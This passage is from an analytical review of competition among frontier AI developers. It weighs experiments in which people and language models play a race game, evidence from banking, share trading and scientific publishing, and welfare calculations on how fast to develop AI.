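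The theory is somewhat concerning because it can easily become an argument for fewer competitors. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95% when there are four. Qi also found that more firms make the race worse, and saw a conflict between safety and antitrust policy. Regular meetings between the largest companies to set safety standards, as the White House accord envisages, may raise antitrust concerns.

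But a compulsory wait needn't keep competitors out. SB 27's limits would apply only to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a very large model. Smaller firms would be free to catch up while the leaders waited. A rule like Anthropic's own, which covers only models that advance the frontier, also falls mainly on whoever is ahead. And companies can agree on the pace of research without agreeing on prices or output, the usual subjects of a cartel.

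Audits and safety reports are more likely to favour incumbents, since a small firm has fewer sales over which to spread their cost. Exempting small firms would avoid this problem, but if those firms catch up, the race becomes closer, and the capability models suggest that close races between hostile rivals are the most dangerous. The exemption would therefore have to end before a challenger reaches the frontier, when it may still be much poorer than the companies it is chasing.

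## Experiments and evidence from other markets

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that adds a friction to an AI race and measures the effect on safety, so the evidence is less direct. Researchers have put people and language models into a simple AI race without changing any friction, and have changed reaction times in games unrelated to AI. Economists have also measured some of the results of competition in banking, share trading and biology, where speed or risk can also be rewarded.

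### People in an AI race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of online participants each ran an imaginary company. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. A Safe move took a company forward one step and an Unsafe move one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit in a round when both chose Safe and 2 units when both chose Unsafe. When only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The company furthest ahead at the end won another 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tied got 50 each.

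Players who won or tied, but not those who lost, could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Under these rules, as in Abraham's game without friction, even the smallest lead wins the whole prize. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the cap is 90% and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59. A player who plays Unsafe once wins the whole prize and faces only a 10% chance of a setback, so that player can expect to earn about 99.

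The middle columns of the table follow from the rules for a nine-round race. The last column shows what participants did from the second round on.

| Cap on setback risk | Expected payoff if both are always Safe | If both are always Unsafe | Share of moves that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

At the lowest cap, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so players have little reason to be careful. At the highest cap, two reckless players lose almost everything they could have earned, but participants chose Unsafe more than half the time.

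The experiment, which 340 people finished, did not confirm the registered prediction that participants would be safer under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. Participants' choices in a separate gambling task didn't predict their moves either. The researchers added the 10% cap after seeing the first results, and Unsafe moves were more common there in a simple comparison. But they ran the risk levels one after another, and the mix of participants changed. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In a regression that allowed for such differences and for the link between paired players, the effect of the cap was not statistically significant.

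A rival's last move was a better predictor of what a player did next. Among players who had just played Safe, the odds of an Unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. The researchers had not planned this analysis. In their registered model, which allowed some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others, the ratio was about 1.3 and was not quite statistically significant. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks.

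The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker still. When both players had just played Safe, being a step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. This estimate was barely statistically significant, and only in the analysis that accounted for each player's first move. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further behind were estimated to be somewhat less likely to play Unsafe again. When the researchers did not separate these cases, they found no clear relation between position and risk-taking.

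The experiment varied only the cap on risk. Each player saw the rival's move at the end of every round, and the leader always took the whole prize, so the results cannot show whether slower news or less responsive customers would have made the race safer.

Researchers could easily add a friction. Suppose a player half a step ahead won 55 units of the prize instead of 100, and the other player won 45. Under the 90% cap, one Unsafe move against a rival that always played Safe would then be worth 58.9, compared with 59 for staying Safe, so the temptation to make that move would be gone. Researchers could test an observation lag just as easily, by showing each player the rival's moves two or three rounds late.

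They would also need to change who suffers from a setback. In this game, the losing player is in the safest position. If the cap is 90% and the rival always plays Unsafe, a player who makes one Safe move finishes just behind and keeps 16.6 units, while a player who matches the rival every time can expect only 6.8. An AI developer couldn't protect itself from a shared disaster by falling behind in this way.

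### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game, each against itself. The researchers behind the human experiment also took part. The table compares the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of moves that were Unsafe |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
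| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Similar averages can hide very different behaviour. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe on almost every move under the 10% cap and almost none under the 90% cap, which is closer to the play the payoffs favour than anything the human participants did. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, but it was a weak predictor of GPT-5-nano's moves. When Pham and colleagues grouped the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

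Instructions also had a large effect. The researchers told some models that their company's chief executive was very cautious and others that the executive loved risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies ever let AI agents make decisions about a race, the instructions could matter as much as the choice of model.

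It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly answered only 22% of questions about how a move changes the state of the race and 17% of questions about expected payoffs. They did not give this test to the seven models in the comparison, and some of those may have understood far more.

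Two of the models also played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of competitors, although several of the theories would suggest they should, but the payoffs also changed with group size. No version of the experiment varied a market friction.

### Reaction time in the prisoner's dilemma

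Friedman and Oprea (2012) tested observation lags more directly in *A Continuous Dilemma*. They paid students in California to play a prisoner's dilemma in 60-second periods, with a new partner each period. Two players who cooperated throughout earned 10 points each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned points at a rate of 14 or 18 a period, while the cooperator earned nothing. Two defectors earned 4 or 8 each.

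In one version, players could change their choice at any moment, and their partner saw the change at once. In a second, they learned their partner's choice only every 7.5 seconds. In a third, they made one choice for the whole period. Once players had some practice, the median pair cooperated for 89% of the period in the first version, 25% in the second and none of it in the third.

Friedman and Oprea then varied the lag in smaller steps. They also derived a formula for the share of time that a typical pair would cooperate:

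c = 1 − √2 × xd/(10 − y)

Here x is the payoff from exploiting a cooperator, y is the payoff when both defect, and d is the lag as a fraction of the period. The predictions for x = 18 and y = 4 are as follows.

| Time before a player can respond | Predicted share of time spent cooperating |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 93% |
| 2 seconds | 86% |
| 4 seconds | 72% |
| 7.5 seconds | 47% |
| 15 seconds or more | 0% |

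The results were close to these predictions. Cooperation never developed with a lag of 15 or 30 seconds, and it rose almost linearly as the lag shrank.

Standard theory predicts no cooperation at any of these lags. Both players know when the period will end, so each should defect just before then. Expecting this, each should defect slightly earlier, and so on back to the start. Friedman and Oprea explained the result by supposing that people ignore very small gains. A player who cooperates until the end, and retaliates only if the other defects, loses at most (x + y − 10)d compared with perfect timing. At the students' natural reaction time of about 0.6 seconds, this is 0.12 points out of roughly 10. With a 7.5-second lag it is 1.5 points, which is large enough to be worth pursuing.

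The payoffs also mattered, and they suggest how demand friction might affect cooperation. When customers barely respond to a lead, exploiting a careful rival is less profitable, so x is lower. With a 7.5-second lag and y at 4, cutting x from 18 to 14 raised cooperation from 50% to 75%. When y was 8, there was no cooperation at either value of x. With immediate responses, the same cut made little difference because players already cooperated about 90% of the time. A weak customer response may therefore help AI developers most when they learn of each other's actions fairly late, but not if a race does them little harm.

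In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) found similar levels of cooperation among 240 participants in Bologna, who could change their choices about six times a second. They varied how long a game lasted and whether players knew when it would end, but kept the lag the same in all games.

| Length of game | Median cooperation if players knew the end | If the end was random |
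|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 84% | 85% |
| 20 seconds, on average if random | 79% | 47% |

This was surprising because a known end usually reduces cooperation in games played round by round. Bigoni and colleagues attribute the result to learning. Some of the games with random endings lasted only a few seconds, too short for defectors to suffer much from losing their partner's cooperation, so players in those games took longer to learn that cooperation was worthwhile.

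Players defected less with practice in every version. At the start, between 25% and 41% of the Bologna players followed a strategy of constant defection. By the last five of their 23 games, the share had fallen to 15% in the short random games and 7% or less in the others. Friedman and Oprea's figures also leave out the first 12 periods of play. AI developers won't have a dozen practice races in which to learn the benefits of restraint.

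AI developers also can't count on repairing a breakdown in cooperation. When one of Friedman and Oprea's players defected early, the pair resumed cooperating 85% of the time, and the episode cost a few cents at most. In an AI race, the first breach could cause the disaster. The student players also saw exactly what their partners had done, so the experiment couldn't reproduce the cases in which late or accumulated evidence prevents false alarms. And they didn't face an opponent they thought would never stop, which is what made faster news harmful in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples.

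In some games, theory implies that even a tiny lag should undo the benefits of an immediate response. Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, tested this in a game about when to act. They found that behaviour approached that of a game without any lag as the lag shrank, and that of a game played in separate rounds as it grew. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore help even if news still arrives with some delay.

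Being able to respond quickly may help larger groups less than it helps pairs. In *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-Goods Experiment*, groups of four decided how much to contribute to a common pool over ten minutes. Some groups could change their contributions at any time, and others only at ten fixed moments. Being able to respond at any time made less difference than it does in simpler dilemmas, apparently because the players had trouble coordinating. The frontier AI race has more than two competitors, so results from pairs probably overstate how much fast news alone would help.

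In the early 1990s, airlines used a computerised system that let them change fares quickly and watch their rivals' fares. Friedman and Oprea recount that, according to the US Department of Justice, this helped airlines cooperate to keep prices high, which cost consumers up to $2 billion. This fits the laboratory results, which suggest that faster observation helps companies cooperate, but in this case the cooperation harmed customers.

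### Bank competition and risk

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks reckless. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) studied large American banks as deregulation exposed them to more competition. Banks with more market power, measured by the ratio of their assets' market value to book value, held more capital. They also paid lower interest rates on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer. Keeley concluded that competition had made the right to run a bank less valuable, so owners had less to lose if their bank failed.

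Boyd and De Nicolò (2005) replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that borrowers choose risks too. Suppose a business borrows 100 and can pick a project that returns 130 with a 90% probability, or one that returns 140 with a 60% probability. If the project fails, the business pays nothing back. At an interest rate of 5%, the business expects a profit of 22.5 from the safer project and 21 from the riskier one. At 15%, it expects 13.5 from the safer project and 15 from the riskier one. A bank without competitors can charge the higher rate, which pushes its customers towards the riskier project, so competition that lowers the rate makes the loan safer.

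Both effects can occur together. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, pointed out that lower interest rates also leave a bank with less income from good loans to cover its losses on bad ones. In their model, the risk of failure can first fall and then rise as the number of banks grows.

More recent evidence supports Keeley, at least for one period. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) compares similar towns in nineteenth-century America with populations just above and below 6,000. A new national bank needed twice as much capital in the larger towns, so competitors could enter the smaller ones more easily. Where entry was easier, banks lent more and local economic activity was higher, but banks also took more risk and were more likely to fail. The friction in this study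 is a barrier to entry, which protects existing firms from new rivals, rather than demand friction or an observation lag.

Keeley's mechanism seems closer to the AI race than Boyd and De Nicolò's, because developers themselves choose how carefully to train and test their models. Boyd and De Nicolò's mechanism could matter for dangers that depend on how customers use a model, but nobody knows whether higher prices would lead customers to use AI more dangerously.

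In Keeley's mechanism, a valuable business makes a bank careful because a risky loan offers a limited gain, while the bank would lose everything if it failed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of when to stop, however, the possible gain grows along with the business, so a firm's size alone doesn't make it more careful.

Of the markets covered here, banking has the risk most like a shared disaster, since one bank's failure can start a panic that brings down healthy banks. But governments can insure depositors and put new money into the banks that remain. They might not be able to do anything comparable after a catastrophe caused by AI.

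### Speed on stock exchanges

The best evidence on rules that slow competitors down comes from share trading. When the price of a share changes on one exchange, offers at the old price may remain open on other exchanges for a fraction of a second. The fastest trader can accept such an offer at the expense of whoever made it, so trading firms spend heavily to be first.

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Unlike ordinary trading data, the messages included orders that arrived too late, so the researchers could see who had lost. A typical share among Britain's 100 largest companies had 537 races a day, about one a minute. Most often, the winner was ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

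An average race was worth about £2, but races made up roughly a fifth of all trading in these shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in races across the world's share markets. Traders who post offers have to charge other investors more to cover their losses in races, and the researchers calculated that ending the races would cut this cost of trading by 17%. Just six firms won 82% of the races, so competition can be intense even among a few firms.

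One proposed remedy is to collect orders over a short interval and process them together in an auction, so that arriving a millionth of a second earlier brings no advantage. This resembles demand friction because it removes the reward for a very small lead without making anyone slower. *Experiments in high-frequency trading* (2019) found that participants in a laboratory market spent less on speed under such auctions than under continuous trading, and that trading cost less.

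A speed bump delays orders. An asymmetric one delays only some of them, such as those that accept an existing offer, which gives the trader who posted the offer time to withdraw it. In *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, Khapko and Zoican let participants in a laboratory market pay for faster technology. Asymmetric bumps reduced their investment in speed by only 20% on average, and lengthening the delay by one standard deviation reduced it by a further 8%. A bump that delays every order equally should reduce investment less, because the fastest trader's order still arrives first.

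A compulsory wait for AI developers likewise leaves whoever finishes first in front, so developers have about as much reason to hurry as before. A rule that reduced the reward for being slightly ahead, as the auctions do, would give them less reason to hurry.

Delays have worked better on real exchanges than this might suggest, although the studies measured the quality of trading and not just spending on speed. *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* examined Betfair, a betting exchange that has delayed orders for more than a decade, and found that when Betfair lengthened the delay, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed and betting volume rose. Chakrabarty, Huang and Jain (2020), in *Effects of a Speed Bump on Market Quality and Exchange Competition*, found that after an exchange introduced a speed bump, traders reacted more slowly and the market worked better.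 Competing exchanges with no plans for a bump lost market share.

So a business that slows its customers down doesn't always drive them away. But those customers benefited directly from the delay, because it protected them from faster traders. Someone choosing between AI models gets no such benefit from picking the one that came out later. The danger is also different, because a trader who loses a race loses only about £2 and can try again a minute later, and the race as a whole wastes money but doesn't threaten to destroy the exchange. Evidence from trading is therefore useful for studying how competitors respond to a delay, but not for measuring how much danger the delay prevents.

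### The race to publish first

Scientists race for credit, and in structural biology we can measure what they sacrifice for speed. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that records objective measures of each structure's quality.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these records to test whether scientists rush important projects more. A scientist who keeps working on a project improves it but risks losing the race to publish, and important projects attract more competitors. Hill and Stein estimated how important each structure would have looked before anyone had solved it. Structures that looked more important attracted more competition, and scientists solved them faster but less well.

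Important proteins may also be harder to work on, which could explain the lower quality of their structures. To test this, Hill and Stein looked separately at researchers whose jobs depended less on publishing first. The link between a structure's promise and its quality was weaker among these researchers. Difficulty alone would have affected both groups, so this suggests that the reward for priority caused at least part of the drop in quality.

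That comparison is the closest these markets come to a test of demand friction, because the groups differ in the reward for being first. It also suggests that a moderate prize can be enough to cause a rush. In a companion study, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that papers from teams that lost a race received only about 20% fewer citations. At that rate, the winner gets about 56% of the pair's combined citations, which is nearly the same as the 55–45 split that removed the temptation in the AI race game under the 90% cap. The difference is that a careless player in that game could lose everything, whereas a biologist who publishes a slightly blurred structure usually suffers very little.

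The right amount of friction in a race thus depends on what the competitors themselves could lose, as in Abraham's game. AI developers may be more like the biologists when a fault causes minor trouble for users, and more like the players when a fault could destroy the company.

Biology also has the advantage that anyone can check the quality of a protein structure in the database soon after its release, whereas there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. If a team rushes and publishes a poor structure, another team can solve the same protein again.

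## Who gains when a race slows

A slower race leaves developers better off in most of the models, but Abraham's total and several others leave out customers, who can lose. If customers respond weakly to differences between products, a firm can raise its price without losing much business. Customers also wait longer for the next system's capabilities if developers hurry less.

A price rise mostly moves money from customers to firms. Society as a whole loses only when the higher price stops people from buying something worth more to them than it costs to supply. A delay hurts both firms and customers, because nobody has the benefits in the meantime. The gain to weigh against these losses is the fall in expected harm from a disaster.

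### An account with four entries

Suppose two AI developers compete hard and release a new system today. Together they earn 4 a year from it, and it leaves customers 10 a year better off after paying for it. With strong demand friction, the developers charge more and take fewer risks. The system comes out two years later, earns them 6 a year and leaves customers 7 a year better off. At a discount rate of 5%, 1 a year forever is worth 20 today.

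Let p be the chance that the fast race ends in disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that friction halves p, and that a disaster destroys the whole value of the system and causes a loss of 720 for everyone else.

| Change caused by the friction | p = 2% | p = 10% | p = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' profits | +40.0 | +40.0 | +40.0 |
| Customers' gains | −60.0 | −60.0 | −60.0 |
| Cost of delayed benefits | −24.7 | −24.7 | −24.7 |
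| Fall in expected loss from disaster | +10.4 | +52.2 | +130.6 |
| **Total welfare** | **−34.3** | **+7.5** | **+85.9** |

The first two rows show the effect of higher prices before any delay or disaster. The delay then reduces the system's value from 260 to 235.3. A disaster costs 1,000 in the fast race (720 plus a system worth 280) and 955.3 in the slow one, so friction cuts the expected loss from 1,000p to about 478p.

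The firms gain at any p, but total welfare rises only if p is above about 8.6%. When p is 2%, the firms' expected profits rise from 78.4 to 107.5, although society as a whole loses. Customers who count only what they get from the system lose unless p is above about 54%.

The break-even point depends heavily on how much the friction reduces risk, and also on whether prices rise. If it cut the risk by a tenth instead of a half, p would have to be above 32% for the friction to be worthwhile. A compulsory two-year wait that halved the risk without changing price competition would be worthwhile at any p above 5.2%. Demand friction is a costly way to make a race safer if a rule can reduce risk as much without raising prices.

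### How much of the hurry is about beating rivals

A race is more wasteful when developers hurry mainly to take business from each other, because one developer's gain is then another's loss. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much of the pressure to hurry comes from this motive. It adds up the hazard rate over the whole dangerous period and calculates how much that total must fall for a lab to accept one more month of delay. At full speed the total is 1.39, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe.

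Three labs choosing a common pace would accept a month's delay for a fall of 0.0025, which is their monthly discount rate. A lab racing against the other two needs a fall 33 times as large:

N·r + κ(N − 1)·q

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, and q is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, set at one half. κ is how strongly winning the prize depends on arriving early. The model sets κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by 2.5.

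| Source of the pressure | Size |
|---|---|
| Discounting, r | 0.0025 |
| Harm to the other labs, (N − 1)·r | 0.0050 |
| Contest for the prize, κ(N − 1)·q | 0.0750 |
| Total | 0.0825 |

The second row arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The table leaves out harm to the public, so the best pace for everyone might be even slower.

The contest's large share comes from how the model is calibrated, not from a measurement. The model sets κ at whatever value makes the labs spend half of their computing power on capability research. Discounting and harm to other labs can't explain that much research, so the contest has to account for the rest. The share also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing only the contest cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, close to the 6% under a common rule. Keeping the contest but making each lab count all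 the danger it causes cuts it to 33%. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

Demand friction, which makes customers care less about who is first, would lower κ. If it halved κ, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49% and the dangerous period would lengthen from 18 months to 29.

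By the model's formula, a common rule would more than triple the labs' joint payoff. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were only 25%, the payoff would rise by about 19%, and the period would still lengthen from 18 months to about 48. The model leaves out prices and customers' gains, so it can't show whether such a wait is worthwhile for customers. They would be using older models, but their share of computing power would rise from 45% to almost 95% because labs would do little capability research.

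Much of the safety comes from the first part of the delay. The best common rule that delays the end of the period by no more than 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, or about 2.3 percentage points per month of delay. Extending the delay to the full 69 months would lower it by about one point a month.

In the same model, labs would choose the slow common pace without a rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. Customers would probably still benefit from price competition. In practice, labs would keep some findings private and publish others late, and foreign rivals would also read what the labs published.

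### Fewer firms

Customers most obviously stand to lose from the proposal to allow fewer competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of doom but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and a firm's success is more likely to end in doom.

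They also found that above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though each expects to lose from success. For example, suppose the winner gets 10, every firm loses 10 in a disaster, and each firm is equally likely to win.

| Firms | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 3.50 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 30% | −1.25 |

With four firms, each would be better off if nobody built the technology. But a firm that withdraws while the other three continue has an expected payoff of −2, because it cannot win and still has a 20% chance of suffering the disaster. Tan explained racing at an expected loss in much the same way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that market size can decide whether firms race at a loss.

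The critical number also determines whether limits on computing power help. More resources for each firm always bring the technology sooner. They also make it safer below the critical number, because firms that expect to gain from success spend part of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous above it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, that the answer might be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by leading private firms to be more careful.

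Another possible remedy is a believable promise by one firm to go slower, which in this model leads its rivals to slow down too. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, however, rivals slow down in response to a little restraint only if the prize is worth more than a certain multiple of what each lab keeps whether it wins or not. Otherwise they speed up. With N labs the multiple is N(N − 2), so the prize must be worth more than three times that amount with three labs and more than fifteen times with five.

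Economists don't agree that fewer firms are safer. One of the three researchers had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that two rivals could be the worst number. In that model the danger depends only on the most reckless player. The pull towards recklessness is

a(N − 1)R / (N(N + R))

where R is the value of winning divided by the loss from a disaster, and a is how strongly a lead affects who wins. If R is 0.1, the pull is strongest with two players and falls as more join, because a small lead is less likely to decide the winner in a crowd. At R = 1, two players and three are equally bad. At R = 10, the pull grows until there are four.

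So if a disaster would be much worse than losing the race, a merger that left two firms instead of three could raise prices and make the survivors more reckless. Whether fewer firms would increase or reduce risk depends on assumptions that nobody has tested, such as whether each extra lab adds its own danger. In a version of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* where each lab does, the contest is fiercest with three labs, but total risk still rises from one lab to five. This evidence is a weak basis for giving up competition, which has known benefits for customers. The case for demand friction is stronger, since lowering *a* reduces the pull in Polborn's model regardless of the number of players.

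Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies asking for common rules need not be acting purely out of public spirit, because such rules relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. As the account with four entries shows, some rules also raise the companies' profits at customers' expense, which gives them another reason to ask.

### When developers are too careful

A race can also be slower than is best for the developers. *To regulate or not* models a race of many rounds in which unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones but may suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. Developers tend to copy whoever earns more.

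In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two unsafe developers reach it s times as fast as two safe ones, so they do better on average if the risk of a setback is below 1 − 1/s. But unsafe behaviour spreads by imitation at any risk below 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, developers take risks that leave them all worse off, and regulation helps. When it is below 33%, enforcing safety would leave them worse off.

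In a long race, the final prize is so distant that the choice between safe and unsafe development depends on income in each round. The researchers found that developers may then be too cautious. For example, suppose the market is worth 4 a round, precautions cost 1 a round, and an unsafe developer wins 60% of the market when competing against a safe one. Inspectors catch an unsafe developer half the time, and it then earns nothing that round. If the risk of a setback is 20%, the paper's formulas give these average payoffs per developer.

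| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 0.96 | 1.20 |

Each developer does better by being safe, whatever its rival does, yet both earn less when both are safe (1 each) than when both are unsafe (1.2 each). This is a prisoner's dilemma in reverse. Developers benefit from being safe partly because they pick up business when inspectors catch an unsafe rival, and that gain disappears when both are safe. The researchers concluded that governments should encourage risk-taking in such cases, for example by monitoring less.

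They found the same problem at moderate risks when monitoring is weak, but that result seems to depend on an omission from the payoff formula for developers who start out safe and then copy a rival's unsafe behaviour. The formula leaves out these developers' own risk of a setback. If it included that risk, caution would no longer spread where unsafe development had the higher payoff.

The paper measures social welfare as the average payoff of the developers, which leaves out harm to the public. In the table, two unsafe developers together earn 0.4 a round more than two safe ones. If their behaviour did more harm to the public than that, caution would be better. The advice to encourage risk might suit a long race to improve translation software, where a setback mainly hurts the firm responsible, but it doesn't apply to dangers that fall mostly on outsiders.

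### How much a disaster would cost

The account with four entries put the loss to outsiders at 720, but a disaster that killed everyone would cost far more. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked how long a society should use an AI that speeds up economic growth and might also end human existence. Let g be the growth rate with AI, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and v the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

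δ·v < g

A year of life in the United States is worth roughly $250,000, judging by what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If AI raised growth to 10% a year and the chance of extinction were 1% a year, the expected loss would be 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the growth, and people should continue. If the chance were 2%, the loss would be 12%, which is more than the growth, and they should stop immediately.

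As people get richer, they value an extra year of life more and extra income less, so at some point they should stop taking the risk, even if the yearly chance of extinction is only 1%. That point depends on how fast extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. Jones gives the following results for 10% growth and a 1% yearly chance of extinction.

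| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of use | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

At a coefficient of 2, well-being has a ceiling, and even infinite income would raise it only a sixth above today's American level. A person with such preferences has little reason to gamble on enormous wealth. Poorer people have more to gain from growth and would accept more risk, so rich and poor countries may reasonably disagree about how fast to go. Polborn recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the first atomic bomb project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, which is a stricter limit than any in the table.

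Jones's valuation greatly changes the earlier account. Suppose the 14 a year that the new system is worth under hard competition equals a tenth of everything people consume. If a disaster killed everyone, the loss of life would be worth 6 × 140 = 840 a year, or 16,800 today. The friction would then raise total welfare whenever p was above about 0.5%, instead of 8.6%. When the danger is extinction, higher prices and a two-year delay are small losses by comparison, provided the friction does halve the risk.

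A safer technology can also justify more development. In Jones's example, a precaution that cut the yearly chance of extinction from 2% to 1% would justify continuing development instead of stopping it, as long as the precaution didn't slow growth too much.

### The cost of waiting

Jones's caution has an important exception. If AI lengthened people's lives, its benefits would be years of life, which are also what people risk losing, and those benefits wouldn't lose value as people got richer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) bases his case against delay on this point. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that stayed under control might cure most of what kills them.

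Suppose people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence didn't kill everyone, it would raise that to 1,400 by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy, compared with never launching it, unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

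Those limits come from comparing launching now with never launching, but most proposals for slowing the race would delay superintelligence only a little. The 60-day wait that Gould and Bostock simulated would delay it by 126 days. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 21 million people would die in that time, or roughly 0.26% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, the wait would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by more than 0.26 percentage points.

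Bostrom also calculated the best time to launch if waiting makes superintelligence safer. When the initial risk is low, launching at once is usually best. When the risk is higher, the best delay is typically a few years and less than ten. If safety improves very slowly, an early launch is favoured because waiting achieves little, unless the danger is so extreme that never launching is better. Bostrom generally favours developing the technology quickly and pausing briefly before full use, but warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

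Counting deaths from delay shortens the best slowdown but doesn't justify the race, if safety research works as well as the model assumes. An average of 40 remaining years of life implies a 2.5% chance of dying each year, or about 0.0021 a month. (The world's actual death rate is less than 1% a year, so this overstates the deaths from delay.) If 0.0021 is added to the labs' discount rate in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, another month of delay must lower total hazard by at least 0.0046 to be justified, up from 0.0025. At full racing speed, a month of delay lowers it by 0.083, or by 0.017 if the chance of catastrophe is 25%. With the deaths included, the best common pace would take between 55 and 69 months in the first case and between about 33 and 48 in the second, compared with 18 for the race.

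Counting the life-years of people alive today also leaves out future generations, who lose everything if humanity dies out and very little if superintelligence comes a few years late. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems and that people would quote it as a case for speed. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people was one part of a fuller moral view, not a stance to adopt on its own. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

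People alive today also differ in how much they gain from speed. Someone who discounts the future at 3% a year and cares only about living to enjoy what AI brings should prefer a race with a 25% chance of catastrophe to the labs' best common rule if their own annual chance of dying is above about 7%. If the chance of catastrophe is 75%, that threshold rises to about 28%. People who are already old or gravely ill would thus lose the most from a slower race, while the young would have more time to enjoy the benefits if the wait made AI safe.
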